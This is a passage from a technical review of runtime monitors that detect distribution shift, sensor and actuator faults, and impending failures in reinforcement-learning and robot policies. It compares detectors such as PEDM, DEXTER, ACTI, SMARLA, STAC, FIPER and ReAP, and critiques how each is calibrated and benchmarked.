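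The other signal is the distance to the nearest training sample, measured as the smallest squared distance between the network's internal features for the current state and those for any stored training state. Like the Selby–Staley metric, it can't detect anything that the features leave out.

In a study with 18 people, those who saw a display with both signals rated the system's usefulness at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the others. The difference in trust (3.32 compared with 2.6) was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). The display barely improved people's predictions of how well the agent would play. The display also included written explanations and the results of hypothetical changes to the game, so the study can't isolate the effect of the two signals.

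### Does disagreement rise when performance falls?

A signal used to trigger the fallback should be high when the policy is about to do badly. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) found some evidence that uncertainty about values behaves this way in two simulated tasks, a rocket landing and a walk through a grid. When they moved the landing pad, or the start and goal on the grid, further and further from their training positions, the variance of ten value estimates rose as the return fell.

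The threshold was the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changed conditions detected, were 0.903 for the rocket and 0.958 for the grid. But if the uncertainty values were normally distributed, this threshold would flag about 16% of familiar samples, which is far too many for a controller that decides several times a second.

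Sedlmeier and colleagues also tried dropout, which needs less computation because it obtains several estimates from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. It did not reliably detect the changes. Between two settings of the grid, its uncertainty estimate fell sharply even though the return also fell, so an operator relying on it would have become more confident in the policy as it got worse.

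*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) more directly tests value uncertainty as a gate, using a simulated power network. Each member of the ensemble predicts a distribution of returns, and the uncertainty score is the average squared distance between these distributions and their average. With 11 members, the score detected unfamiliar conditions with an AUROC of 0.986, only slightly above the 0.977 of the best of four conventional novelty scores.

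Value uncertainty was much better than the novelty scores at ranking episodes by how much harm the unfamiliar conditions did. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, compared with between −0.16 and −0.22 for the novelty scores. Its correlation with the added penalty for breaking the network's limits, such as voltage limits, was 0.46, compared with at most 0.11 for the novelty scores. So two scores can detect a change almost equally well even when only one of them indicates whether the change matters.

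The designer collected states where the policy did much worse than a reference controller, and set the gate's threshold so that only 10% of those states would score below it. This limits missed bad states, whereas conformal calibration on clean episodes limits false alarms. With this threshold, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost. When the designer allowed 20% of the bad states to score below the threshold, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess. Handing over 61.5% of episodes at random would remove about 61.5% of the excess, even if the optimiser removed all of it whenever it ran. The gate is clearly better than that, but the learned policy kept control in well under half of the episodes at either setting.

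Instead of random priors, this ensemble used a training objective that rewarded members for giving different mean values, to prevent them from all converging on the same answer. The raw scores weren't comparable between separately trained ensembles, so each ensemble needed its own threshold.

Zanger and colleagues replace the ensemble with one trainable network, u, and one fixed random network, g, as in random network distillation. They construct an artificial reward for which g is the exact value function:

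$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

The trainable network, u, learns values from this reward. It can recover g only if the data cover the policy's later steps as well as the present one, so the squared difference between u and g measures value uncertainty. For infinitely wide networks, this measure is provably equivalent to the variance of an ensemble. In a simulated grid world, agents had to reject tasks they couldn't perform to get the highest score. The method did about as well as large ensembles with much less computation.

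### When all the networks agree on a wrong value

Random priors make the ensemble members disagree where data are missing, but they don't help where the data are wrong. If a simulator gives the truck better brakes than it really has, every member learns the same overestimate of the value of following closely, and adding members would only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

Ensemble members can also agree because they all lack the same information. If none of the warehouse robot's inputs reveals the clear ice, every member estimates the value for a dry floor. The stopped vehicle on the highway caused no disagreement until it came within sensor range. If that range had been 70 m instead of 200 m, the alarm would have come too late, because hard braking takes 78 m.

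Agreement also doesn't mean that an action is safe. In an example from Osband and colleagues, an observer who has seen many tosses of a coin can be almost certain that the probability of heads is one half, but still can't predict the next toss. Similarly, the members may agree closely, and correctly, on a low value for going through the doorway that the warehouse robot often clipped in training. The coefficient rule would still allow the robot to go through if no other action qualified with a higher mean.

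Checking the value itself could catch the doorway. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a controller that uses value estimates to decide when to switch between a learned policy and a fallback assumed to reach the goal. It also notes that learned value estimates are imperfect. If all the networks overestimate an action in the same way, the action will pass both checks because its value looks high and the networks agree. The operator can detect the error only by comparing a prediction with what happens, such as the reward received or the robot's next position.

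## Can a model of normal behaviour reveal faults in sensors, actuators and dynamics?

A monitor can look for faults by using a dynamics model of how the machine normally responds to commands. The model is usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The designer trains it on episodes of normal operation, and while the policy runs, the monitor compares each prediction with the state that follows. A large error suggests that a sensor, an actuator (a motor or other part that carries out commands) or the surroundings no longer behave as they did in training.

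Suppose the warehouse robot is rolling at 1.0 m/s and the policy tells it to brake. One step later, its speed would be 0.8 m/s on a dry floor but is 0.98 m/s on ice. The robot often travels at 0.98 m/s, often brakes, and often slows from 1.0 to 0.98 m/s when it coasts, so only the combination of speed, command and next speed shows that the wheels aren't gripping. The monitor therefore has to score the state, action and next state together, as a transition (s, a, s′).

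A good policy can hide a fault by correcting for it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, disturbed four simulated control tasks by changing body masses, altering the policy's commands or pushing on the robot. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, even severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. The states stayed normal, and monitors that received only states had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.55. Two of these monitors reached about 0.65 when they also received the actions, and a dynamics model reached 0.96.

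### The smallest of 1,000 errors

Haider and colleagues call their detector the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). They ran the trained policy for 50 clean episodes and trained five networks on random resamples of 90% of the data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next state, so it can represent ordinary randomness.

At each step, the monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in total, and measures how far each one is from the real next state. The score is the smallest error:

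$$h_t = \min_{b,k}\ \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\hat s^{\,(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

where b numbers the networks, k numbers the samples and D is the number of coordinates.

The minimum error works well because one correct prediction is enough to show that a transition is normal. Suppose the robot's load sometimes shifts, so that it normally stops after either 10 or 20 cm. The average prediction, 15 cm, is always off by 5 cm, but some samples lie close to each distance, so the smallest error is tiny in both cases. If a fault makes the robot slide for 60 cm, every sample is far off and even the smallest error is large. In tests by Haider and colleagues, the minimum did better than the mean, median or maximum. With enough samples, the minimum would approach zero even for faults, but they did not see this with 200 samples per network.

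They also tried scoring each step by the spread of the predictions, without using the real next state. This gave AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.74 on the four tasks, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest error. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident errors in anomalous states. Another, simpler reason is that the spread, like disagreement about values, stays low on clear ice that the inputs don't reveal and doesn't reflect the slide that follows.

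PEDM's high scores were for severe disturbances, which changed the simulation or the commands by up to 100%. For changes of 1%, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because the small changes affected the policy's reward by no more than 1%.

### Noise that lingers

A monitor that scores one transition at a time can miss a disturbance that is slight at each step but lasts. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes a long series of similar errors instead of random ones. They model this with noise in which each value depends on an earlier one:

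$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here ε<sub>t</sub> is a new random value at each step, and φ sets how strongly the noise persists. The policies trained with uncorrelated noise (φ = 0). Partway through each test episode, the noise became correlated but its level stayed the same. In a second version, each noise value depended on the one two steps earlier.

To see why a one-step prediction cannot detect this change, suppose the true state is constant and the noise has variance σ² throughout. A model trained on uncorrelated noise learns that the current reading doesn't help predict the next one, so it predicts a distribution with variance σ². Each correlated reading, taken alone, fits that prediction as well as an uncorrelated one does. The errors have the same distribution before and after the change, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the simplest test, where the observation contained only noise,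 PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 on the two versions.

The change shows up only in how successive readings relate to each other. The variance of the step from one reading to the next is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_t - Y_{t-1}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\phi)$$

With φ = 0.95, this falls from 2σ² to 0.1σ². The readings become unusually smooth, which a monitor that checks only for large errors will not detect.

Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, scores the latest ten steps together. For each coordinate of the state, it computes many statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. It scores each coordinate's statistics with a separate isolation forest, then averages the scores. An isolation forest is a collection of random trees that keep splitting the training data at random values, and an unusual point tends to end up on its own after only a few splits.

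In the noise-only test, DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83. In three control tasks with correlated noise in the observations, it beat every other detector in 17 of 18 settings, while PEDM averaged 0.59.

A second version, DEXTER+C, accumulates evidence with a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum):

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A\right)$$

where A<sub>t</sub> is the DEXTER score and Ā is its average on clean data. Ordinary scores roughly cancel out, but a long run of slightly high ones adds up. In the noise-only test, DEXTER+C took an average of 20 steps to detect the first version and 28 to detect the second. The same rule applied to PEDM's scores ran to the 200-step limit in both.

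The alarm threshold is meant to give false alarms in 1% of clean episodes, but the printed calibration procedure leaves out the reset at zero. A sum with the reset is never lower than one without it, so following the procedure as printed would give false alarms in more than 1% of clean episodes.

Nasvytis and colleagues also tested DEXTER and PEDM on the earlier disturbances, in two tasks. DEXTER had a higher average AUROC on minor disturbances (0.74, against 0.65 for PEDM) but a much lower one on severe disturbances (0.65, against 0.93), so it does not replace PEDM. They point out that DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data, which may explain why it did worse than PEDM on severe disturbances. That doesn't explain why DEXTER did worse on severe disturbances than on minor ones, which barely affected the policy. They suggest that combining the two detectors might work best.

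### What a guarantee on transitions covers

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call a transition out-of-distribution if its probability differs between training and deployment. They also want the detector to flag states that the agent rarely visited in training.

The detector uses several conditional variational autoencoders. Given the current state, each network compresses the next state into a short code and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction tends to be accurate for transitions that were common in training and poor for rare ones. The action doesn't have to be a separate input, because the trained policy always takes the same action in a given state.

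The threshold is set by running M clean transitions through N autoencoders and sorting all M × N reconstruction errors. A new transition raises an alarm only if all N of its errors exceed a chosen percentile, such as the 95th. This is a form of conformal calibration. Under training conditions, an error exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time on average across the autoencoders. The chance that all N errors exceed it can't be higher than that average, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 5% per transition. Over a clean episode of 500 steps, that allows up to about 25 false alarms on average.

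Conformal calibration on clean data limits only false alarms. Prashant and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as a guaranteed true positive rate, meaning that the detector catches a known share of out-of-distribution transitions. They assume that the calibration set is large enough and representative of the scores seen in training, but a detection guarantee also requires an assumption about how far a fault raises the error. In the constant-state example, correlated noise leaves each one-step error looking normal, so it would trigger alarms no more often than clean data does. Prashant and colleagues report improvements in detection of up to 17% over earlier methods.

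### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench, using LunarLander. In this simulation, a policy has to land a spacecraft. The state is eight numbers, and the policy can fire the left, main or right engine or do nothing. They fitted the detectors to 30 clean episodes from one policy and tested them on 20 episodes per fault. Five faults alter the recorded readings after the flight, while the other four act during it, so the policy responds to them.

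PEDM had the highest mean AUROC, 0.874. A detector that computes statistics over a moving window came second with 0.839, and the other six scored between 0.495 and 0.730. The table gives the best detector for each fault and how many steps it took to raise an alarm, out of a maximum of 334. "State density" means a detector that estimates how common the current state was in clean data.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Mean delay (steps) |
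|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Engine command stuck | State density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Movements gradually scaled up | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
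| Readings delayed by up to ten steps | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements scaled only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because they are real readings from a few steps earlier, and two successive delayed states form a real transition. The only sign of a fault is that the recorded action isn't the one that caused the transition, and there is no sign when the two actions are the same.

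The low score for the main-engine fault may owe something to how the benchmark labels steps. Every step after the onset counts as faulty, but the movement is abnormal only when the main engine fires. If that happens in a share f of the steps, a monitor that detects all of those and is at chance on the rest has an AUROC of

$$f \times 1 + (1-f) \times 0.5 = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

With f = 27%, this is about 0.636, the same as PEDM's score. But PEDM's mean delay was 334 steps, so it didn't raise an alarm for this fault in any of the 20 episodes.

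PEDM was slow to detect every fault on which it ranked first, because its threshold was the highest score in held-out clean data, which a single unusual step can make very high. For scaled movements, the window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899) than PEDM but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

Detection also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 was for movements scaled to 2.2 times their normal size. When movements were only 15% larger than normal, its AUROC was 0.608.

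The best detector for the stuck engine was the state-density detector, which uses no information about actions. The log records the command sent to the engine, not what the engine did, but the fault soon drives the craft into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues warn that the detector therefore detects the consequences of the fault and does not diagnose the actuator.

### Comparing each run with a clean twin

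Haider et al. and Nasvytis et al. both tested their detectors by starting a disturbance partway through an episode and comparing the scores after the onset with those before it. This test favours any score that rises over time. For example, a score that only counted the steps since the start of the episode would get an AUROC of 1, because every value after the onset is higher than every value before it. Real scores can also drift, because a landing has different phases and the model may predict some of them less well.

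The remedy in OOD-RL-Bench is matched-time comparison, which compares steps of a faulty episode with the same steps of a clean episode run with the same random seed. The stopwatch gives both runs the same set of scores, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The LunarLander detector that dropped to 0.539 with this matching measures how quickly a trajectory diverges from similar stretches of clean data. It had scored 0.901 without the matching. PEDM's mean AUROC fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. To check for drift directly, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later steps of clean runs as faulty. The divergence detector scored 0.812 on these imaginary faults, and five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

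Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. In two of Haider and colleagues' tasks, the robot moves briefly at the start and then stays almost still. Several detectors gave their highest scores to the opening movement, and their AUROCs for minor disturbances fell as low as 0.23.

The matched fault-free run controls for time, but not for other differences that arise after the fault begins. A craft with a stuck engine may soon be in a quite different position from the craft in the matched run, so part of the difference in score reflects its position. The method is also only for testing, since an operator has no fault-free run of the current flight to compare against.

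### Fifteen detectors in six environments

One policy in one environment is a narrow basis for ranking detectors. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same team, extends the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The environments are LunarLander, a swinging two-link arm, three walking or running robots and a small version of Breakout.

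The new detector, ACTI, is based on the physics idea of comparing a process with its time reversal. One network predicts the change from the current state to the next, given the action, and a second predicts the change from the next state back to the current one. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit, in the hope that transitions that are merely hard to predict will be hard in both directions, so that the difficulty cancels out.

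ACTI had the highest mean AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and the gap was wider for the weakest faults (0.923 compared with 0.827). But a version with only the forward network raised alarms about two steps earlier, a statistically significant difference, and its AUROC was 0.002 higher, which is not significant. The team therefore recommends the forward-only version.

That version is simple enough to write down. Let q be the probability density that the forward network gives to the observed transition, and let μ(t) and σ(t) be the mean and standard deviation of −log q at step t of clean episodes. The monitor computes

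$$z_t = \frac{\left|-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \mu(t)\right|}{\sigma(t)}$$

and averages the latest 20 values. The absolute value means that an unusually good fit also raises the score.

The averaging seems to matter most. At the middle level of fault severity, averaging 20 steps instead of using one raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 but added four steps of delay. That gain is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately, and the comparison doesn't show how PEDM would do with the same averaging. Setting μ and σ separately for each time step added another 0.009, but this wouldn't suit a robot that runs continuously rather than in distinct episodes.

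Including the action in the model raised the AUROC by only 0.010, probably because the policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so a model that knows the state can infer the action. Delayed readings break this link. On LunarLander, the version of ACTI without actions scored 0.517 for delayed readings, close to chance, while the version with actions scored about 0.68. In Breakout, the difference was much smaller (0.662 compared with 0.680).

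In an earlier pilot with one policy, the team compared scores before and after the onset, and the benefit of actions appeared to be 0.09, nine times as large. When they labelled the later steps of clean runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to find faults. The main results compare scores at matched times, so they don't include this effect.

An AUROC of 0.958 still allows many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 95% of faulty steps, ACTI also flags 12.8% of clean ones, and PEDM flags 22.0%. The detection delays use a looser standard, counting the first alarm after the fault begins at a threshold that flags about 5% of clean steps. ACTI took 11.1 steps on average and PEDM took 12.5, but a monitor that drew its scores at random would take only about 19 at the same threshold.

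### Faults missing from the main comparison

The main comparison covers only the four faults, out of nine, whose severity the team could control in all six environments: random noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck actuator. The team checked this before testing any detector. To pass in an environment, a fault had to have at least five distinct levels of effect, and a higher setting couldn't produce a markedly smaller effect. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. The team had wanted at least six faults that passed in every environment but lowered the minimum to four, also before testing any detector.

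| Fault left out | Environments where it passed | Why it failed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time | 5 | Too few distinct levels of effect |
| Movements scaled | 3 | Simulation became unstable |
| Movements gradually scaled | 3 | Simulation became unstable |
| Readings delayed | 2 | Effect shrank at higher settings |
| Movements scaled only for certain actions | 2 | Too few levels, or the action was too rare or too common |

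The reversal with delayed readings may come from repetitive movement. If a robot's gait repeats every ten steps, a reading delayed by ten steps almost matches the robot's current position, while one delayed by five steps doesn't.

These exclusions avoid choosing fault levels that happen to favour one detector, but they change which faults the headline figure of 0.958 covers. Three of the four remaining faults corrupt sensor readings, and none directly changes how the machine responds to a correctly executed command. The figure therefore doesn't apply to changes such as ice on the floor or a heavier load.

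Results for the omitted faults, in the environments where they passed, are more uneven. For scaled movements, ACTI scored about 0.96 on the two-link arm but 0.805 on LunarLander. For delayed readings, the best score was 0.733 on LunarLander and 0.720 in Breakout. When the change affected only certain actions, no detector exceeded 0.65 on the two-link arm, but in Breakout ACTI reached 0.894 and PEDM only 0.600. Averaging may help here, because it carries the evidence from each abnormal step over to the normal steps that follow.

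## Can a monitor predict failure directly?

A monitor can also estimate, from the episode so far, whether the episode will end in failure if the policy keeps control. Unlike a novelty score, a failure predictor could learn that the warehouse robot often clips a certain doorway, even though the doorway is not unusual.

To learn to predict failure, a monitor needs recorded episodes that ended in failure as well as successful ones. When failures are too rare or too dangerous to collect, the designer has only successful episodes, and the monitor can't learn what leads to failure. The designer instead picks a score that measures a warning sign, such as erratic plans, and uses the successful episodes to find out how high that score normally gets.

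### From action values to a failure probability

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that learns from both safe and unsafe episodes. It is for agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value from a fixed set. The monitor reads only the Q-values, so it works the same way whether the agent's input is an image or a few sensor readings.

It begins by sorting states into groups. It divides each action's value by a bucket width, d, and rounds up to a whole number. Two states belong to the same group if these numbers match for every action.

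For example, with two actions and d = 0.2, a state with values 0.53 and 0.71 is in the same group as one with 0.58 and 0.75, but a state with 0.53 and 0.85 is in another group. In a highway driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

The monitor then represents the episode as a list with one entry per group. Each entry is 1 if the agent has visited that group so far and 0 if it hasn't. The list doesn't record the order or number of visits.

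A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data, learns to classify these lists from complete episodes labelled safe or unsafe. While the agent runs, the monitor updates the list at every step and averages the trees' outputs to get a failure probability. With m trees, a mean output of p̄ and a standard deviation of σ, it also computes the interval

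$$\bar p \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

and raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues treat this as a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability. But it measures only how much the average would vary with a different set of trees, and adding trees shrinks it without adding any information about failures. If σ is 0.4, the rule raises an alarm at a p̄ of about 0.42 with 100 trees and 0.49 with 10,000. Using the upper end in effect lowers the threshold slightly.

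The monitor can work even if the Q-values are wrong. If the agent overrates the doorway, the forest can still learn that episodes with that pattern of values often fail. But if a safe corridor produces the same values, the monitor can't distinguish it from the doorway.

### How early the alarms came

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a violation occurs if the cart goes more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and a violation occurs if it crosses the left border. In the highway task, a violation is a collision. The team ran 1,000 test episodes per task and let each one continue after an alarm to see whether a violation followed.

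| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes in the training data | 215 of 2,200 | 279 of 2,200 | 222 of 4,000 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Mean step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Mean steps left before the violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |
| Fewest steps left | 67 | 57 | 1 |

The first two results are very good, but on the highway the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and more of its alarms were false than correct. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that the alarms came about halfway through the episodes. That is roughly true on the highway too, but the episodes there were so short that an alarm left only about three decisions, and sometimes only one.

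The collisions that the monitor predicted happened at about step 7 on average. Zolfagharian and colleagues also report an F1 score of 85% at step 15, and 92% at step 20 for a version that counts visits to each group. Most of those collisions had already happened by those steps, so these scores are weak evidence that the monitor can warn early. The version that counts visits also raised more false alarms, 67 instead of 46.

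They recommend the upper end of the interval because it gives the earliest alarms. I would question this choice for Cart-Pole, because using p̄ itself cuts the false alarms from 11 to 2, delays the average alarm by only about seven steps, and still leaves at least 46 steps.

 

Waiting helps much less on the highway, where it removes only 6 of the 46 false alarms.

The test episodes came from the same conditions as the training episodes, so these results don't cover changes in conditions, such as ice on the road. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the 50% threshold after comparing it with 25% and 75% on the same 1,000 episodes, which may make the figures slightly optimistic.

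### Plans that keep changing

The other monitors in this section watch robots that learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Many of these robots plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Agia's monitor, STAC, uses this to detect erratic behaviour. Each time the robot plans, STAC samples many possible plans. The end of the old plans covers the same moments as the start of the new ones, so STAC measures the statistical distance between the two sets of actions for those moments and adds it to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

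Comparing sets of plans works better than comparing single plans. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample a plan to go left and then one to go right, even though its distribution of plans hasn't changed.

In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC flagged 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. The average alarm came after 7 seconds with familiar boxes and 15 seconds with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. On a real robot pushing a chair, it flagged eight of ten failures, after 10 seconds on average.

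A robot can also carry out a bad plan consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC flagged only 44% of failures. Agia adds a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the model flagged 93% of the failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it is only useful for failures that develop slowly.

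STAC's running total also partly reflects how long a run has lasted. Suppose successful runs last 100 steps and add one point per step, and the threshold is 110. A failed run that continues to a 200-step limit will trigger an alarm at step 111, even if its plans are no more erratic than usual. Run length can't fully explain the alarms, because Agia finds that the total grows faster in failed runs. But an alarm at any point in a failed run counts as correct in these tests, and Agia describes the system as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them.

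Römer and colleagues point out another problem. When a robot commits to one side of the obstacle, its new plans all go left while half of the old ones went right, so STAC's distance jumps although nothing is wrong. Their monitor, FIPER, uses the entropy of the proposed actions instead. It sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of samples in bin i. If half the plans go left and half go right, in two tight clusters, the entropy is 1 bit however far apart the clusters are. If the plans are spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, it is 3 bits, even though the variance may be much smaller. The score therefore separates a choice between two clear options from a plan that is vague.

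FIPER raises an alarm only if both this score and the distillation error are too high. This combined rule caught about 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes.

### Monitors that learn from robot failures

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier monitor called SAFE, a small network that reads the policy's internal features at each step and estimates the risk that the episode will fail. SAFE learns from labelled successes and failures, and its threshold, which varies with time, comes from successful runs. SAFECAST adds episodes in which the researchers reran the policy after deliberately changing the conditions, by placing extra objects in the scene or rewording the robot's instructions.

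The main results are F1 scores, averaged over a range of thresholds. On a real robot running a policy called π0, the extra episodes raised the average from 0.41 to 0.54. With another policy, π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. But a monitor that always predicts failure would score 0.73 and 0.77 on the same tests. If a share p of episodes fail, its F1 score is

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

so a score of 0.73 means that about 58% of the π0 episodes failed. SAFECAST's average score for π0 stayed below 0.73 at every threshold setting.

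This doesn't prove that the monitor is useless. A monitor that caught half the failures with no false alarms would have an F1 score of only 0.67, yet would be far more useful than a permanent alarm. F1 isn't a good guide when failures are this common. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC, but it covers only the part of the curve that their thresholds reach, so 0.5 doesn't represent chance.

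*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the robot's next actions will do. One network scores the current camera images for signs of failure. A second uses the image features and the proposed actions to predict the features that will follow, and the first network's scoring layer then rates those predicted features. The proposed actions clearly matter, because replacing them with actions from another episode of the same task lowered the second network's balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.665.

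ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both. If each score alone would flag 15% of successes, ReAP's rule could flag up to 30% of them and FIPER's at most 15%. However, FIPER's rule would miss any failure that only one score detects.

Liu and colleagues ran several monitors on the same simulated episodes. They report the balanced accuracy A, the mean alarm time D as a fraction of the episode (a missed failure counts as 1), and a combined score B, which is the average of 1 − D and the true-negative rate. The separate rates follow from these:

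$$\text{TNR} = 2B + D - 1, \qquad \text{TPR} = 2A - \text{TNR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures flagged, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of successes not flagged. The table gives the results for two policies.

| Policy | Monitor | TPR | TNR | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 22% | 0.24 |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 88% | 0.52 |
| π0 | SAFE | 84% | 89% | 0.38 |
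| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 96% | 0.40 |
| π0.5 | STAC | 75% | 36% | 0.35 |
| π0.5 | FIPER | 85% | 78% | 0.49 |
| π0.5 | SAFE | 55% | 78% | 0.61 |
| π0.5 | ReAP | 86% | 71% | 0.31 |

STAC raises alarms early mainly because it flags most episodes, including successful ones. The thresholds were meant to flag between 5% and 25% of successes. Part of the reason it flags more may be that some of the threshold rules Liu and colleagues considered limit false alarms at each moment, not over a whole episode. ReAP has the best combined score for both policies, but it catches fewer failures than FIPER on π0 and raises more false alarms on π0.5.

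On real robots, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. Each figure comes from 40 episodes, and only about ten of the plate-stacking episodes were failures.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

SMARLA is the only one of these monitors that was tested on reinforcement learning. The approach behind SAFECAST and ReAP should carry over to it fairly easily, since it needs only recorded episodes, their outcomes, and either the policy's internal features or camera images together with proposed actions.

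STAC is harder to transfer because it needs overlapping plans. Liu and colleagues couldn't apply it to OpenVLA, a robot policy that chooses one action at a time, as most reinforcement learning policies do. Entropy is easy to compute for a policy that outputs action probabilities. But some reinforcement learning algorithms reward random actions to encourage exploration, so high entropy may reflect the training method rather than difficulty with the current situation.

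One advantage of reinforcement learning is that trial and error produces many failures. Uesato and colleagues used such failures to choose test cases. A monitor could also learn from these failures, provided the finished policy still fails in similar ways.

### Good policies provide few failures

The Cart-Pole agent failed in 215 of the episodes used to train its monitor, or about 10%. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes would need about 215,000 episodes to produce as many failures. Römer and colleagues note that producing failures deliberately can endanger a real robot and its surroundings.

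An alarm is also less likely to be correct when failures are rare. If the highway monitor kept its present error rates but only one episode in 1,000 ended in a collision, 1,000 episodes would produce about 49 false alarms and 0.7 correct ones.

Deliberately changing the conditions is one way to get more failures. In simulation, π0 failed in 16 of SAFECAST's 452 ordinary training episodes and in 15 of the 87 with changed conditions. But when Rajaprakash and colleagues also changed things such as lighting and table textures, the monitor generally did worse than with extra objects and reworded instructions alone.

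### Failures of a new kind

A monitor trained on past failures may not detect a new kind. SMARLA's list has no entry for a group of states that never came up in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when it enters such a group, but chose to ignore these groups because they were rare in the tests and the predictions were still accurate. In a new situation, most of the groups might be missing from the list, and the estimated probability of failure would hardly change. Counting the missing groups would take little computation and give a novelty score to use alongside that estimate.

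Liu and colleagues tested this kind of weakness by leaving three of ten tasks out of ReAP's training. Its balanced accuracy on those three was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when it had trained on all ten. Accuracy fell even though they had set the thresholds using successful runs of the three held-out tasks, which an operator might not have.

### What the labels leave out

In Cart-Pole, an episode also ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, but Zolfagharian and colleagues don't count this as a violation. Their monitor predicted all 99 violations, but because of this labeling it learned to classify a falling pole as safe. An operator who wants to predict falls too would need to relabel the episodes and retrain the monitor.

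The same movement can be a success or a failure depending on the instruction. Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 *not* to do its usual task and reversed the test for success. Its success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%, so it often did the task anyway. A monitor that receives only camera images, like the first part of ReAP, cannot recognise this failure.

Labels for whole episodes also don't show when things went wrong. ReAP's training target is 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. If an image appears a tenth of the way through an episode, and 80% of episodes fail from that situation, its average target is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the score can't be read as a failure probability. Liu and colleagues found that the rising target still worked better than labelling every moment of a failed episode as a failure. A threshold that varies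 with time can partly compensate for the low early scores.

### Alarms that come too late

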